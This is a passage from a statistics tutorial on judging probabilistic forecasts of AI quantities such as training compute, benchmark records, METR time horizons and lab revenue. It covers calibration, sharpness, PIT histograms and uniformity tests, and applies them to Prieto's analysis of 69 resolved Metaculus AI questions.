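# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of training compute, benchmark scores and other continuous AI quantities

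## Forecasts of continuous AI quantities and what makes one good

A probabilistic forecast of a continuous quantity spreads probability over all the values the quantity might take. Meteorologists issue such forecasts for wind speed, and the Bank of England issues them for inflation. People who follow AI now make them for quantities such as the compute used to train the largest model or the revenue of a leading lab. These forecasts are awkward to judge because each is a whole distribution, while the outcome is a single number. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) start from this mismatch in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, and most of the terms used below come from their answer to it.

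### The quantities

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. One question open for 2026 is whether Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, will estimate that a training run has used more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Charts of training compute use a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase covers the same distance. On an ordinary scale that reached 5 × 10²⁷, a run a hundred times smaller would sit one percent of the way along and be hard to tell from zero. Compute also tends to grow by multiplication, so a forecaster's uncertainty is easier to express as a factor ("within a factor of three") than as a number of operations.

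A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right, so it must lie between 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes scores as following an S-curve as models improve. Weak models all score near 0% and strong models all score near 100%, so the benchmark separates models only in between. Forecasters usually predict the record, meaning the best score any model has reached by some date, which cannot fall. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the record on 21 December 2025 was 18.8%. A forecast made that day of the record at the end of 2026 should therefore have put all its probability between 18.8% and 100%.

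METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Its 50% time horizon, as Fithian (2026) defines it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. (A forecast's horizon, by contrast, is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome.) METR's newest capability update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, dated 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal increases in difficulty.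 Fithian re-estimated the figures using 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Revenue has no ceiling and can grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion, about 800 times as much, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A question about "Anthropic's revenue in 2026" also has to name the measure, because otherwise it could settle on very different numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $17 billion for the third quarter, a pace of $68 billion a year. Run-rate revenue, which companies usually get by scaling a recent month up to a full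 year, was about $71 billion on 30 September and about $81 billion a month later, according to company disclosures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* (2026).

### A predictive distribution, drawn in words

The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to every possible value of a quantity before it is known. The outcome is the quantity's actual value, as used to settle the forecast. For example, Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a market called *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into one number per model, and unlike a benchmark score it has no maximum. In March 2026 the traders' bets implied the probabilities in the second column below. The other two columns follow by arithmetic.

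| Highest index score in 2026 | Probability | Density, per index point | CDF at the top of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 155 | 1.8% | | 1.8% |
| 155–160 | 4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 160–165 | 11% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 4.2% | 37.8% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 3.8% | 85.8% |
| 180–185 | 7% | 1.4% | 92.8% |
| 185 and above | 7% | | 99.8% (rounding) |

The density is probability per unit of the quantity. Between 170 and 175 it is 29% divided by five points, or 5.8% per point. The density is highest in this range and falls on both sides. Multiplying a range's density by its width gives the probability that the quantity lands in that range. The two open-ended ranges have no density in the table because nobody can tell from the market how far out their probability extends.

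The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), gives the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. Here F(170) is 37.8% and F(175) is 66.8%. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where the density is highest.

A quantile, the inverse of the CDF, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile. In this market it falls between 170 and 175, where the CDF passes 50%. If the 29% probability in that range is spread evenly, the median is about 172.1. Under the same assumption for the other ranges, the 20% quantile is about 165.8 and the 80% quantile about 178.5.

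A forecast on a yes-or-no question about a number gives one point of a CDF. For example, a 30% chance of a training run above 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP means that F(5 × 10²⁷) = 70%, but leaves the rest of the curve unspecified.

A forecasting question also needs to define its outcome. The Manifold market settles on the highest index score that Epoch AI has reported as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI re-normalizes the index, the latest official scores count. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person settling the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

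### How forecasts arrive

Few forecasters give a complete CDF. The most complete forecasts come from platforms such as Metaculus, where a forecaster on a continuous question submits a density over an interval and the probabilities that the outcome lies below or above it, with the total probability equal to 1. All of the platform's older questions had closed bounds, meaning that their wording ruled out outcomes beyond the interval, but newer ones can leave either end open. In one review, the platform counted 88 resolved continuous questions about AI, with 13,683 predictions from 1,114 users. An evaluator can see the full forecast inside the interval, but beyond an open bound can see only the total probability and not how it is distributed. This matters when a quantity exceeds the range that the question's writer thought sufficient.

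Individuals more often publish a few quantiles. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as around 15 hours and her 80th as around 40. These quantiles divide the possible outcomes into four ranges holding 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of her probability. Since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24, the forecast is close to symmetric on a log scale, though skewed towards longer horizons when measured in hours. The top 20% has no stated upper limit and might stop at 60 hours or run to 1,000, so an evaluator who needs a full CDF has to assume a shape for it.

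Surveys can provide even less information. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a stricter measure, the longest task that a model completes with 80% success. Its group medians for the end of 2026 are 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 for the public. A group median is the middle answer among many people, so it doesn't show how unsure any one of them was.

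An interval forecast gives two limits and the probability that the outcome will fall between them. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, include a forecaster who offers odds of at least 99 to 1 that the outcome will fall inside the interval. Cotra's outer quantiles form a central 60% interval, from 15 to 40 hours, with 20% on each side. A bare "90% interval" may be less informative, because the forecaster need not have split the other 10% evenly. A forecast interval is also easily confused with a confidence interval around a measurement. Cotra cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval reflects uncertainty in measuring a model that already existed. Anyone forecasting METR's published figure has to allow for both this uncertainty and uncertainty about progress.

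Statistical models typically produce samples. Weather services take their best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, perturb it many times, run each version forward and treat the results as draws from the predictive distribution. A trend model of AI progress can do the same by drawing a starting level and a doubling time from their plausible ranges, computing where the quantity ends up on the target date, and repeating this several thousand times. The share of draws at or below x then serves as F(x). The sample can be small. One method that Gneiting and colleagues test for wind speed takes the current speed as its guess for two hours ahead, applies each of that rule's 19 most recent errors to it, and sets any negative result to zero. The forecast consists of the 19 resulting numbers. With so few draws the tails are crude, because values outside the sample's range get zero probability.

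### Why distance from the median is not enough

The natural way to evaluate a forecast is to compare its central estimate with the outcome, which shows whether the forecast was too high or too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that an earlier survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth. This comparison doesn't show whether the forecasters had given the actual revenue a fair chance or almost ruled it out.

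Cotra's forecast has a median of 24 hours and quantiles of 15 and 40 hours, with 20% of the probability above 40. An invented rival forecast has the same median but quantiles of 21 and 27 hours. If METR's longest reported figure at the end of 2026 is 40 hours, both medians will miss by 16 hours, but the rival will have made a much stronger claim that failed. Cotra gave 40 hours or more about a one in five chance, while any ordinary bell-shaped curve through the rival's quantiles, on hours or on their logarithm, puts the chance below one in a thousand.

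Now suppose the figure comes in at 25 hours. Both medians miss by one hour, but this time the rival's narrower forecast would have been more useful for planning, because it placed 60% of the probability between 21 and 27 hours. Cotra's quantiles imply only about a sixth for that range, if her distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Distance from the median scores the two forecasts equally in both cases because it doesn't account for the width of the distributions, which is where they differ. It also doesn't separate a forecaster's error from the difficulty of the question. When nobody could have predicted a quantity precisely, even the best available forecast will often have a median far from the outcome.

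### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts can be compared on how specific they are and on their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events that it declares to have probability p occur with relative frequency p. For continuous quantities, this means that about one outcome in five should fall below the forecaster's 20% quantiles, half below the medians, and nine in ten inside the central 90% intervals. The share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability is called coverage. Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and it can be assessed only over a series of them. A single outcome of 40 hours doesn't show whether a forecaster who gave such values a 20% chance is well calibrated.

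Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. It does not depend on the outcome, so anyone can measure it as soon as the forecast is made, for instance by the width of the 90% interval. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, because a forecast that puts nearly all the probability on one value is extremely sharp but will usually be wrong.

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows why an evaluator needs to check both calibration and sharpness. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and issued the distribution that generated the outcome. Another ignored μ and issued the long-run distribution of outcomes every round, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The informed forecaster's central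 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes, and the uninformed forecaster's contained 90.7%. Coverage doesn't distinguish the two, but the informed forecaster's intervals averaged 3.29 units wide and the other's averaged 4.65. Similarly, someone who gave every AI laboratory the same distribution of revenue growth, based on past records, without looking at any laboratory's accounts could be perfectly calibrated but of little use.

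Gneiting and colleagues conclude from this that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasters whose probabilities match observed frequencies, the best is the one with the most concentrated distributions. Rewarding sharpness alone would encourage forecasters to overstate their confidence. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that this goal is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast, which matches the process generating the outcomes, but they do not prove it in general. They prove a weak version for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time. If such a forecaster is calibrated, the variance of the forecast is at least as large as the average variance of the true distributions. They also construct a two-round case in which a forecaster is calibrated on average across the rounds, although the two forecast distributions have less total variance than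 the true ones. The principle is a sound working rule, with known exceptions under loose definitions of calibration.

All of this uses only the issued forecasts and the outcomes. The restriction comes from the statistician A. Philip Dawid's prequential principle, which dates from *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). In the later formulation by Dawid and Vovk, a test of a forecaster may depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes. Two strategies that gave identical forecasts for the events that occurred must therefore get the same grade, even if their forecasts would have differed had events gone differently. An elaborate simulation and a hunch must also get the same grade if they gave the same distribution. The quality of the reasoning may still help someone decide whom to trust next year, but it isn't part of evaluating this year's forecasts.

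Dawid considered forecasts made in sequence, with each outcome known before the next forecast. Respondents to AI surveys tend to forecast a dozen quantities on one day, and the outcomes are all settled on a later day. The version by Gneiting and colleagues allows for this, because forecasts may be indexed by time, place or subject, and an earlier outcome need not be available when the next forecast is made.

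Two tools quantify these ideas. The probability integral transform (PIT) locates each outcome within the forecaster's own distribution. Over many forecasts, it shows whether outcomes land in the low, middle and high parts as often as the stated probabilities imply. A proper scoring rule measures a forecast's overall quality, combining calibration and sharpness in one number that can be used to rank competing forecasters. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting a distribution they do not believe.

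## The probability integral transform, step by step

The probability integral transform (PIT) of a forecast is F(y), the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome y. It is the share of probability that the forecast placed at or below the outcome. An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT of 0.5, and an outcome at the 90% quantile has a PIT of 0.9. Since a PIT always lies between 0 and 1, an evaluator can pool forecasts of compute, revenue and benchmark scores in a single chart, whatever their units. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. In 1984, Dawid proposed using it to check forecasts.

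If a forecast is correct, its PIT is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. To prove this, suppose that the outcome Y comes from F itself and that F is continuous. Pick any p between 0 and 1, and let x be the largest value at which F(x) = p. Since F never decreases, and exceeds p everywhere beyond x, the PIT is at most p exactly when Y is at most x. So

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ x) = F(x) = p.

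If a quantity falls at or below p with probability p for every p between 0 and 1, it is uniformly distributed on that interval. The argument works for any continuous F, so the PITs will be uniform even if a forecaster issues a different distribution for every question, as long as each distribution is correct.

Now suppose the forecast has density f but the outcome comes from a distribution with density g. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, show that the PIT has density g(x)/f(x) at F(x). This ratio is above 1 where the forecast gave too little probability and below 1 where it gave too much, so a chart of many PITs shows where in the distribution the forecaster went wrong.

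### A worked case: the largest training run by February 2023

Metaculus asked how many petaFLOPS-days of compute the largest AI training run would have used by February 2023. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The platform's forecast combined the views of 31 people and had a horizon of 670 days. Its quartiles (the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) were 26,933, 57,278 and 116,672 petaFLOPS-days. The question resolved at 31,713 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

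The outcome lies between the lower quartile and the median, so the PIT must be between 0.25 and 0.5. A more exact figure requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. The median is 2.1 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 2.0 times the median, so the forecast is nearly symmetric on a log scale. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal, should therefore fit well. The calculation goes as follows:

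1. In base-10 logarithms, the quartiles are 4.430, 4.758 and 5.067, and the outcome is 4.501.
2. The mean of the normal distribution equals the median, 4.758.
3. The quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.349 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is (5.067 − 4.430) / 1.349 = 0.472.
4. The outcome is (4.501 − 4.758) / 0.472 = −0.54 standard deviations from the mean.
5. The standard normal CDF, written Φ, gives Φ(−0.54) = 0.29, which is the PIT.

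The published record for this question also gives 29%. A normal distribution fitted to the same quartiles without taking logarithms gives 35%, and it puts about 19% of its probability on negative amounts of compute. The two results differ only because the fitted distributions have different shapes. Taking the logarithm of both a complete forecast and its outcome doesn't change the PIT, because the same values still lie below the outcome.

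The median was 1.8 times the outcome, but the forecast was wide, and a correct forecast produces a PIT at least this far from 0.5 nearly 60% of the time. A single PIT is weak evidence for or against a forecaster, whether it is near the middle or as low as 0.03.

### Distributions with lumps of probability

The proof only works if F is continuous, but some forecasts put a lump of probability on a single value. For example, a forecast of a benchmark record may do this because the record might not move. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the FrontierMath Tier 4 record will still be 18.8% when the question settles, and spreads the other 70% over higher scores. If the record doesn't move, F at the outcome is 0.30. Over many such questions, even a perfect forecaster would have 30% of their PITs at exactly 0.30 and none below it.

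The randomised PIT removes this artefact. Write F(y−) for the forecast probability strictly below the outcome, and draw a random number V uniformly between 0 and 1. Then

u = F(y−) + V × [F(y) − F(y−)].

In the example, F(y−) is 0 and F(y) is 0.30, so an unchanged record produces a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.30. A higher record produces an ordinary PIT, because the formula reduces to F(y) where F has no jump at the outcome. If the forecast is correct, this PIT is uniform between 0.30 and 1, and the two cases occur 30% and 70% of the time, so the values overall are uniform between 0 and 1. To avoid the random draw, an evaluator can instead count the unchanged record as a third of an outcome in each of the first three tenths of the range.

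Open bounds on Metaculus need similar treatment. If a forecast puts 8% of its probability above the top of the question's range and the outcome lands there, the evaluator knows only that the PIT is between 0.92 and 1.

A forecast issued as a sample has all its probability in lumps, one at each draw. For these forecasts, meteorologists usually record the outcome's rank among the draws. Nineteen draws divide the number line into 20 intervals, and if the outcome comes from the same distribution as the draws, it is equally likely to fall into any of them. A chart of these ranks over many forecasts is called a rank histogram, and it is read like a histogram of PITs.

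### Reading a PIT histogram

To draw a PIT histogram, an evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counts the PIT values in each. Gneiting and colleagues say 10 or 20 bins are generally enough. For small samples, they prefer to plot the cumulative share of PIT values and compare it with the diagonal line that uniform values would follow.

The table gives exact long-run shares for three faulty forecasts of outcomes that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s produces a PIT of at most p with probability Φ(m + s × Φ⁻¹(p)), where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal. Every bin would hold 10% if the forecast were correct.

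| PIT | Half as wide as it should be (s = 0.5) | Twice as wide (s = 2) | Right width, half a standard deviation too low (m = −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1 | 26.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 7.6% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 5.3% | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 5.0% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 5.0% | 19.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 5.3% | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 6.0% | 10.1% | 12.4% |
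| 0.8–0.9 | 7.6% | 4.1% | 14.9% |
| 0.9–1 | 26.1% | 0.5% | 21.7% |

The narrow forecast produces a U shape, with 52% of outcomes in the two end bins instead of 20%. The eight middle bins correspond to the central 80% interval, so the actual coverage of that interval is only 48%. The wide forecast produces a hump, with almost empty end bins. When forecasts are consistently too low, outcomes tend to fall high in the predicted distributions and the histogram slopes upward. Forecasts that are consistently too high produce a downward slope.

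A U shape can also come from bias that changes with conditions, as Hamill (2001) warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. Meteorologists commonly read it as a sign of too little spread. Suppose that all of a forecaster's distributions have the right width, but half are one standard deviation too high and half are one too low. Their average error is zero, and a pooled histogram would have 20% of outcomes in each end bin and about 6% in each of the two middle bins. Widening every distribution would flatten the histogram without correcting either bias. If the evaluator can separate the two groups, for example because the forecaster is too optimistic about one subject and too pessimistic about another, a histogram for each group will show the biases as opposite slopes.

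Diebold and colleagues suggest using the histogram to correct later forecasts. The histogram estimates the ratio g/f, so multiplying a new forecast density by the histogram's height at each point should bring it closer to the truth. For the narrow forecast in the table, this would multiply the density in the outer tenths by 2.6 and halve it in the middle. They warn that with few past outcomes, the estimate of the ratio can be so poor that the correction makes the new forecast worse.

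Chance also makes histograms uneven. One published record of Metaculus questions on AI contains 69 resolved questions. If the forecasts were perfect and the 69 PITs independent, each of ten bins would hold about seven on average. Any given bin would hold between 2 and 12 about 98% of the time, but there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one of the ten fell outside that range. A single tall bin is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the forecasts. The narrow forecast in the table would put about 18 outcomes in each end bin, which is hard to attribute to chance.

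### Formal tests of uniformity

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of PITs at or below p with p itself and uses the largest gap over all p. For a reasonably large number n of independent PITs, a gap above about 1.36/√n would occur less than 5% of the time if the forecasts were correct. The test is better at finding a misplaced centre than a wrong width. In the long run, the largest gap is 0.16 for the half-width forecast in the table and 0.20 for the one that is too low. The 5% threshold falls to 0.20 at about 47 forecasts but reaches 0.16 only at about 71, even though halving the width is a gross error.

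The Cramér–von Mises test uses the squared gap, added up over the whole range. With the PITs sorted from smallest to largest as u₁ to uₙ, its statistic is

1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − uᵢ]²,

and values above about 0.46 are significant at the 5% level. Because every part of the range contributes, this test can pick up a moderate error spread over many values that never produces one large gap.

Diebold and colleagues object that such tests "generally provide no guidance as to why" they reject a forecaster. Knowing only that the PITs aren't uniform doesn't tell a forecaster whether to widen the next forecasts or move them. Neither statistic depends on the order of the PITs, although the thresholds for both assume that the PITs are independent. Diebold and colleagues recommend histograms that show how much each bin could vary by chance, and a separate check for dependence.

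Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, with Applications to Risk Management*, converts each PIT into a normal score, z = Φ⁻¹(u). If the forecasts are correct, the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The compute question's score is −0.54, from step 4. The test fits a model in which each score may depend on the one before it, estimating the scores' mean, variance and correlation between neighbours. It then compares this model's fit with the fit when the mean is set to 0, the variance to 1 and the correlation to 0. A mean far from 0 indicates bias, a variance above 1 indicates that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and a correlation indicates that errors persist.

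This approach needs much less data when the fault is one of these three. If neighbouring scores are uncorrelated, the likelihood-ratio statistic is

n × (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the scores, and the 5% threshold is 7.8. The half-width forecast has m = 0 and s² = 4, so apart from sampling noise it passes the threshold after five forecasts. The forecast that is half a standard deviation too low has m = 0.5 and s² = 1, and takes 32. The threshold itself is only approximate with so few forecasts, but the contrast with the 71 needed for Kolmogorov–Smirnov is large. Berkowitz reports good power with samples as small as 100, where he finds that earlier methods often miss errors.

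The test checks only the mean, variance and correlation of the scores, so it can miss scores that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but the wrong shape. Ghalanos's *BerkowitzTest* describes a software version that adds a Jarque–Bera test, which checks whether the scores' skewness and tail weight match those of a normal distribution. The software also offers a variant that concentrates on one tail. A single outcome outside a forecast's range breaks the calculation, because its PIT is 0 or 1 and its normal score is therefore infinite. The model of dependence may also be wrong, and *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) proposes a test that doesn't require the evaluator to specify one.

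### Independence of successive PITs

If a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and every forecast is correct given everything known at the time, the PITs are independent as well as uniform. Each PIT is uniform whatever the earlier PITs were, so earlier PITs carry no information about later ones. Diebold and colleagues prove this by writing the joint density of the outcomes as a product of one-step densities and transforming each in turn.

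They illustrate the value of this second condition with 8,000 simulated daily returns on a financial asset. The returns have heavy tails, and volatile days tend to follow volatile days. They used the first 4,000 days to fit models and the last 4,000 to evaluate four sets of forecasts:

- A standard normal distribution, issued every day, produced a "butterfly" histogram with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. Too many returns were either very small or very large.
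- The long-run distribution of the first 4,000 days, also issued every day, produced an almost perfect histogram. But the PITs clustered, with values near 0 and 1 in volatile periods and values near 0.5 in calm ones.
- A model that tracked volatility but assumed a normal shape for each day removed the clustering and left a weaker butterfly.
- A model with both changing volatility and heavy tails passed both checks.

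Judged by the histogram alone, the second set would have passed, although those forecasts gave the same chance of a crash on calm and volatile days. Diebold and colleagues found the clustering with correlograms, which chart the correlation between values a given number of days apart. They applied them to the PITs' deviations from their mean and to the squares, cubes and fourth powers of those deviations. The squares matter here because a volatile period produces PITs near both 0 and 1, whose positive and negative deviations cancel in the plain correlation. They also tested forecasts on 4,298 days of real returns from the S&P 500 share index between 1979 and 1995. Standard normal forecasts again produced the butterfly and strong clustering, and a model with changing volatility removed the clustering.

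PITs aren't expected to be independent when forecasts overlap, even if the forecasts are perfect. Someone who forecasts two days ahead every day issues Tuesday's forecast before learning how Monday's turned out, so a surprise on Wednesday can affect both outcomes. The authors suggest splitting the series into odd-numbered and even-numbered forecasts and testing each half separately at half the usual significance level. Many AI forecasts overlap by a year or more, which leaves far fewer separate series to test.

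### Flat histograms from poor forecasts

The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues that separated coverage from sharpness also shows that a uniform histogram can't distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. The informed forecaster knows each round's mean, μ, while the uninformed, or long-run, forecaster issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. Over many rounds the outcomes follow that distribution, so the proof at the start of this section applies to the long-run forecaster too, and both have uniform PITs.

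The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty that is smaller when more of the forecast probability lies close to the outcome, does separate them. Its expected value is 1/√π, or 0.56, for the informed forecaster and √2/√π, or 0.80, for the long-run one. Gneiting and colleagues also included two other forecasters whose histograms look flat, and obtained these averages over 10,000 rounds:

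| Forecaster | Forecast in each round | Average width of 90% interval | Average CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | one of three faulty forecasts, at random | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Long-run | normal, mean 0, variance 2 | 4.65 | 0.78 |

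The unfocused forecaster is wrong in every round, but the errors cancel exactly. Let x be the p-quantile, measured from μ, of the forecast whose extra copy is shifted up. The forecast whose copy is shifted down is the same curve moved one unit to the left, so its p-quantile is x − 1. The outcome falls below these points with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). The average of the two is p, because that average is also the first forecast's cumulative probability at x.

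Gneiting and colleagues adapt Hamill's forecaster from an example in Hamill's 2001 paper. It issues three kinds of faulty forecast equally often. One is half a standard deviation too high, one is half a standard deviation too low, and one is centred correctly but has a standard deviation 1.3 times too large. When the two biased kinds are pooled, 12.7% of PIT values fall in each end tenth of the histogram, compared with 4.8% for the wide kind. Across all three kinds the share is 10.1%, and the cumulative distribution of the PITs never differs from a uniform one by more than 0.0032, so an evaluator would need tens of thousands of forecasts to notice the difference. Separate histograms would slope in opposite directions for the two biased kinds and show a hump for the wide kind, but the evaluator could draw them only by knowing which forecasts were of which kind.

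Another check compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues call agreement marginal calibration. The unfocused forecaster fails because the average forecast has variance 2.5 while the outcomes have variance 2, and Hamill's forecaster fails for a similar reason. The long-run forecaster passes because its forecast is the distribution of outcomes, so only sharpness or a score reveals the lost information. The forecasts must also share a unit, because averaging a forecast of training compute with a forecast of a benchmark percentage would be meaningless.

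Mitchell and Wallis argue in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that the example is unrealistic in some ways for time-series forecasting. They call it "an insecure foundation" for the claim that existing calibration checks are inadequate in practice. For instance, μ in each round is unrelated to μ in the round before. If μ had a correlation of 0.8 between successive rounds, the long-run forecaster's normal scores would have a correlation of 0.4, because μ accounts for half the variance of the outcomes. The informed forecaster's scores would remain uncorrelated, so a test of independence could distinguish the two forecasters. This objection is persuasive for daily returns or weekly inflation forecasts. It applies less to a survey that asks about a dozen different AI quantities on one day, because the answers have no natural order in which to look for such correlation.

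Real forecasts can also pass the histogram check and be worse than forecasts that fail it. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods for predicting wind speed two hours ahead at an American wind farm, using 5,136 forecasts per method from May to November 2003. The simplest method took the current speed and added its own recent errors, and its PIT histogram looked uniform. A standard time-series model had a hump-shaped histogram, and its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of the outcomes. But its 90% intervals were narrower than the simple method's, averaging 6.55 metres per second rather than 7.51, and its average CRPS was better, at 1.12 rather than 1.20. A third method, which also used readings from nearby weather towers, had a uniform-looking histogram, 90% intervals averaging 5.31 metres per second, and an average CRPS of 0.97.

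## The transform applied to 69 resolved AI forecasts

A PIT histogram of AI forecasts requires a set of resolved questions with full forecast distributions. Metaculus has such a set because in 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the platform. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously, including the question about the largest training run by February 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) used the PITs of these 69 forecasts to check whether forecasters had expected too much progress or too little.

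Prieto used Metaculus's aggregate of its users' forecasts from when each question closed to new predictions. Between 26 and 100 people had forecast on each question, with prize money at stake, and the horizons ranged from four months to two years. A high PIT means that progress was faster than forecast, except on five questions about perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, where a lower number is better. Prieto reversed the PITs for these five, replacing u with 1 − u. For example, the best perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark in January 2022 was 20.25, and the forecast had given an 8% chance of a number that low, so the reversed PIT is 0.92. Reversal doesn't affect the test for uniformity, because if u is uniform between 0 and 1, so is 1 − u.

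### Pooled and separate results

With all the questions pooled, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject uniformity at the 5% level, and Prieto found no evidence of bias. Across the four categories of question, the results differed. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this result was consistent with no bias.

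Prieto published the calculations in a spreadsheet that lists each PIT as a whole percentage. All the figures in this table are calculated from those entries. A PIT that falls exactly on a boundary counts in the higher fifth.

| Category | Questions | PITs in each fifth, lowest first | Mean PIT (95% interval) | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (5% limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | 32 | 4, 2, 8, 4, 14 | 0.63 (0.52–0.74) | 0.28 (0.23) |
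| Papers | 17 | 9, 3, 5, 0, 0 | 0.23 (0.13–0.32) | 0.47 (0.32) |
| Compute | 10 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.24 (0.08–0.40) | 0.51 (0.41) |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 0 | 0.37 (0.21–0.54) | 0.36 (0.41) |
| All | 69 | 20, 11, 17, 7, 14 | 0.44 (0.36–0.51) | 0.13 (0.16) |

The pooled forecasts pass because the errors partly cancel. All 14 outcomes in the highest fifth come from benchmark questions, while 16 of the 20 in the lowest fifth come from the other categories. Sorting the questions by category reveals the pooling problem Hamill warned about.

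Prieto compared mean PITs across categories using 95% intervals and a regression. The interval for benchmarks doesn't overlap the intervals for papers or compute, and it overlaps the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. In the regression, which used benchmarks as the baseline, each of the other categories had lower PITs, with every p-value below 0.01.

The benchmark forecasts were also too narrow. Going by the quartiles in the spreadsheet, only 10 of the 32 benchmark outcomes (31%) fell between the forecast's lower and upper quartiles, where half should have been. In the other categories combined, 21 of 37 (57%) did.

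Prieto suggests the split may mean that AI advanced surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lagged behind. However, Prieto doubts that all the questions measure AI progress. The number of new papers over about six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Machines in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, mainly run numerical simulations, and some of the leading ones have no GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models.

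The doubt is particularly important for compute, because only two of the ten compute questions asked about the largest AI training run. Six were about the TOP500 and two were about graphics card performance per dollar. The category's low average is therefore weak evidence about whether people overestimate training compute.

### Entries that clash with their own quartiles

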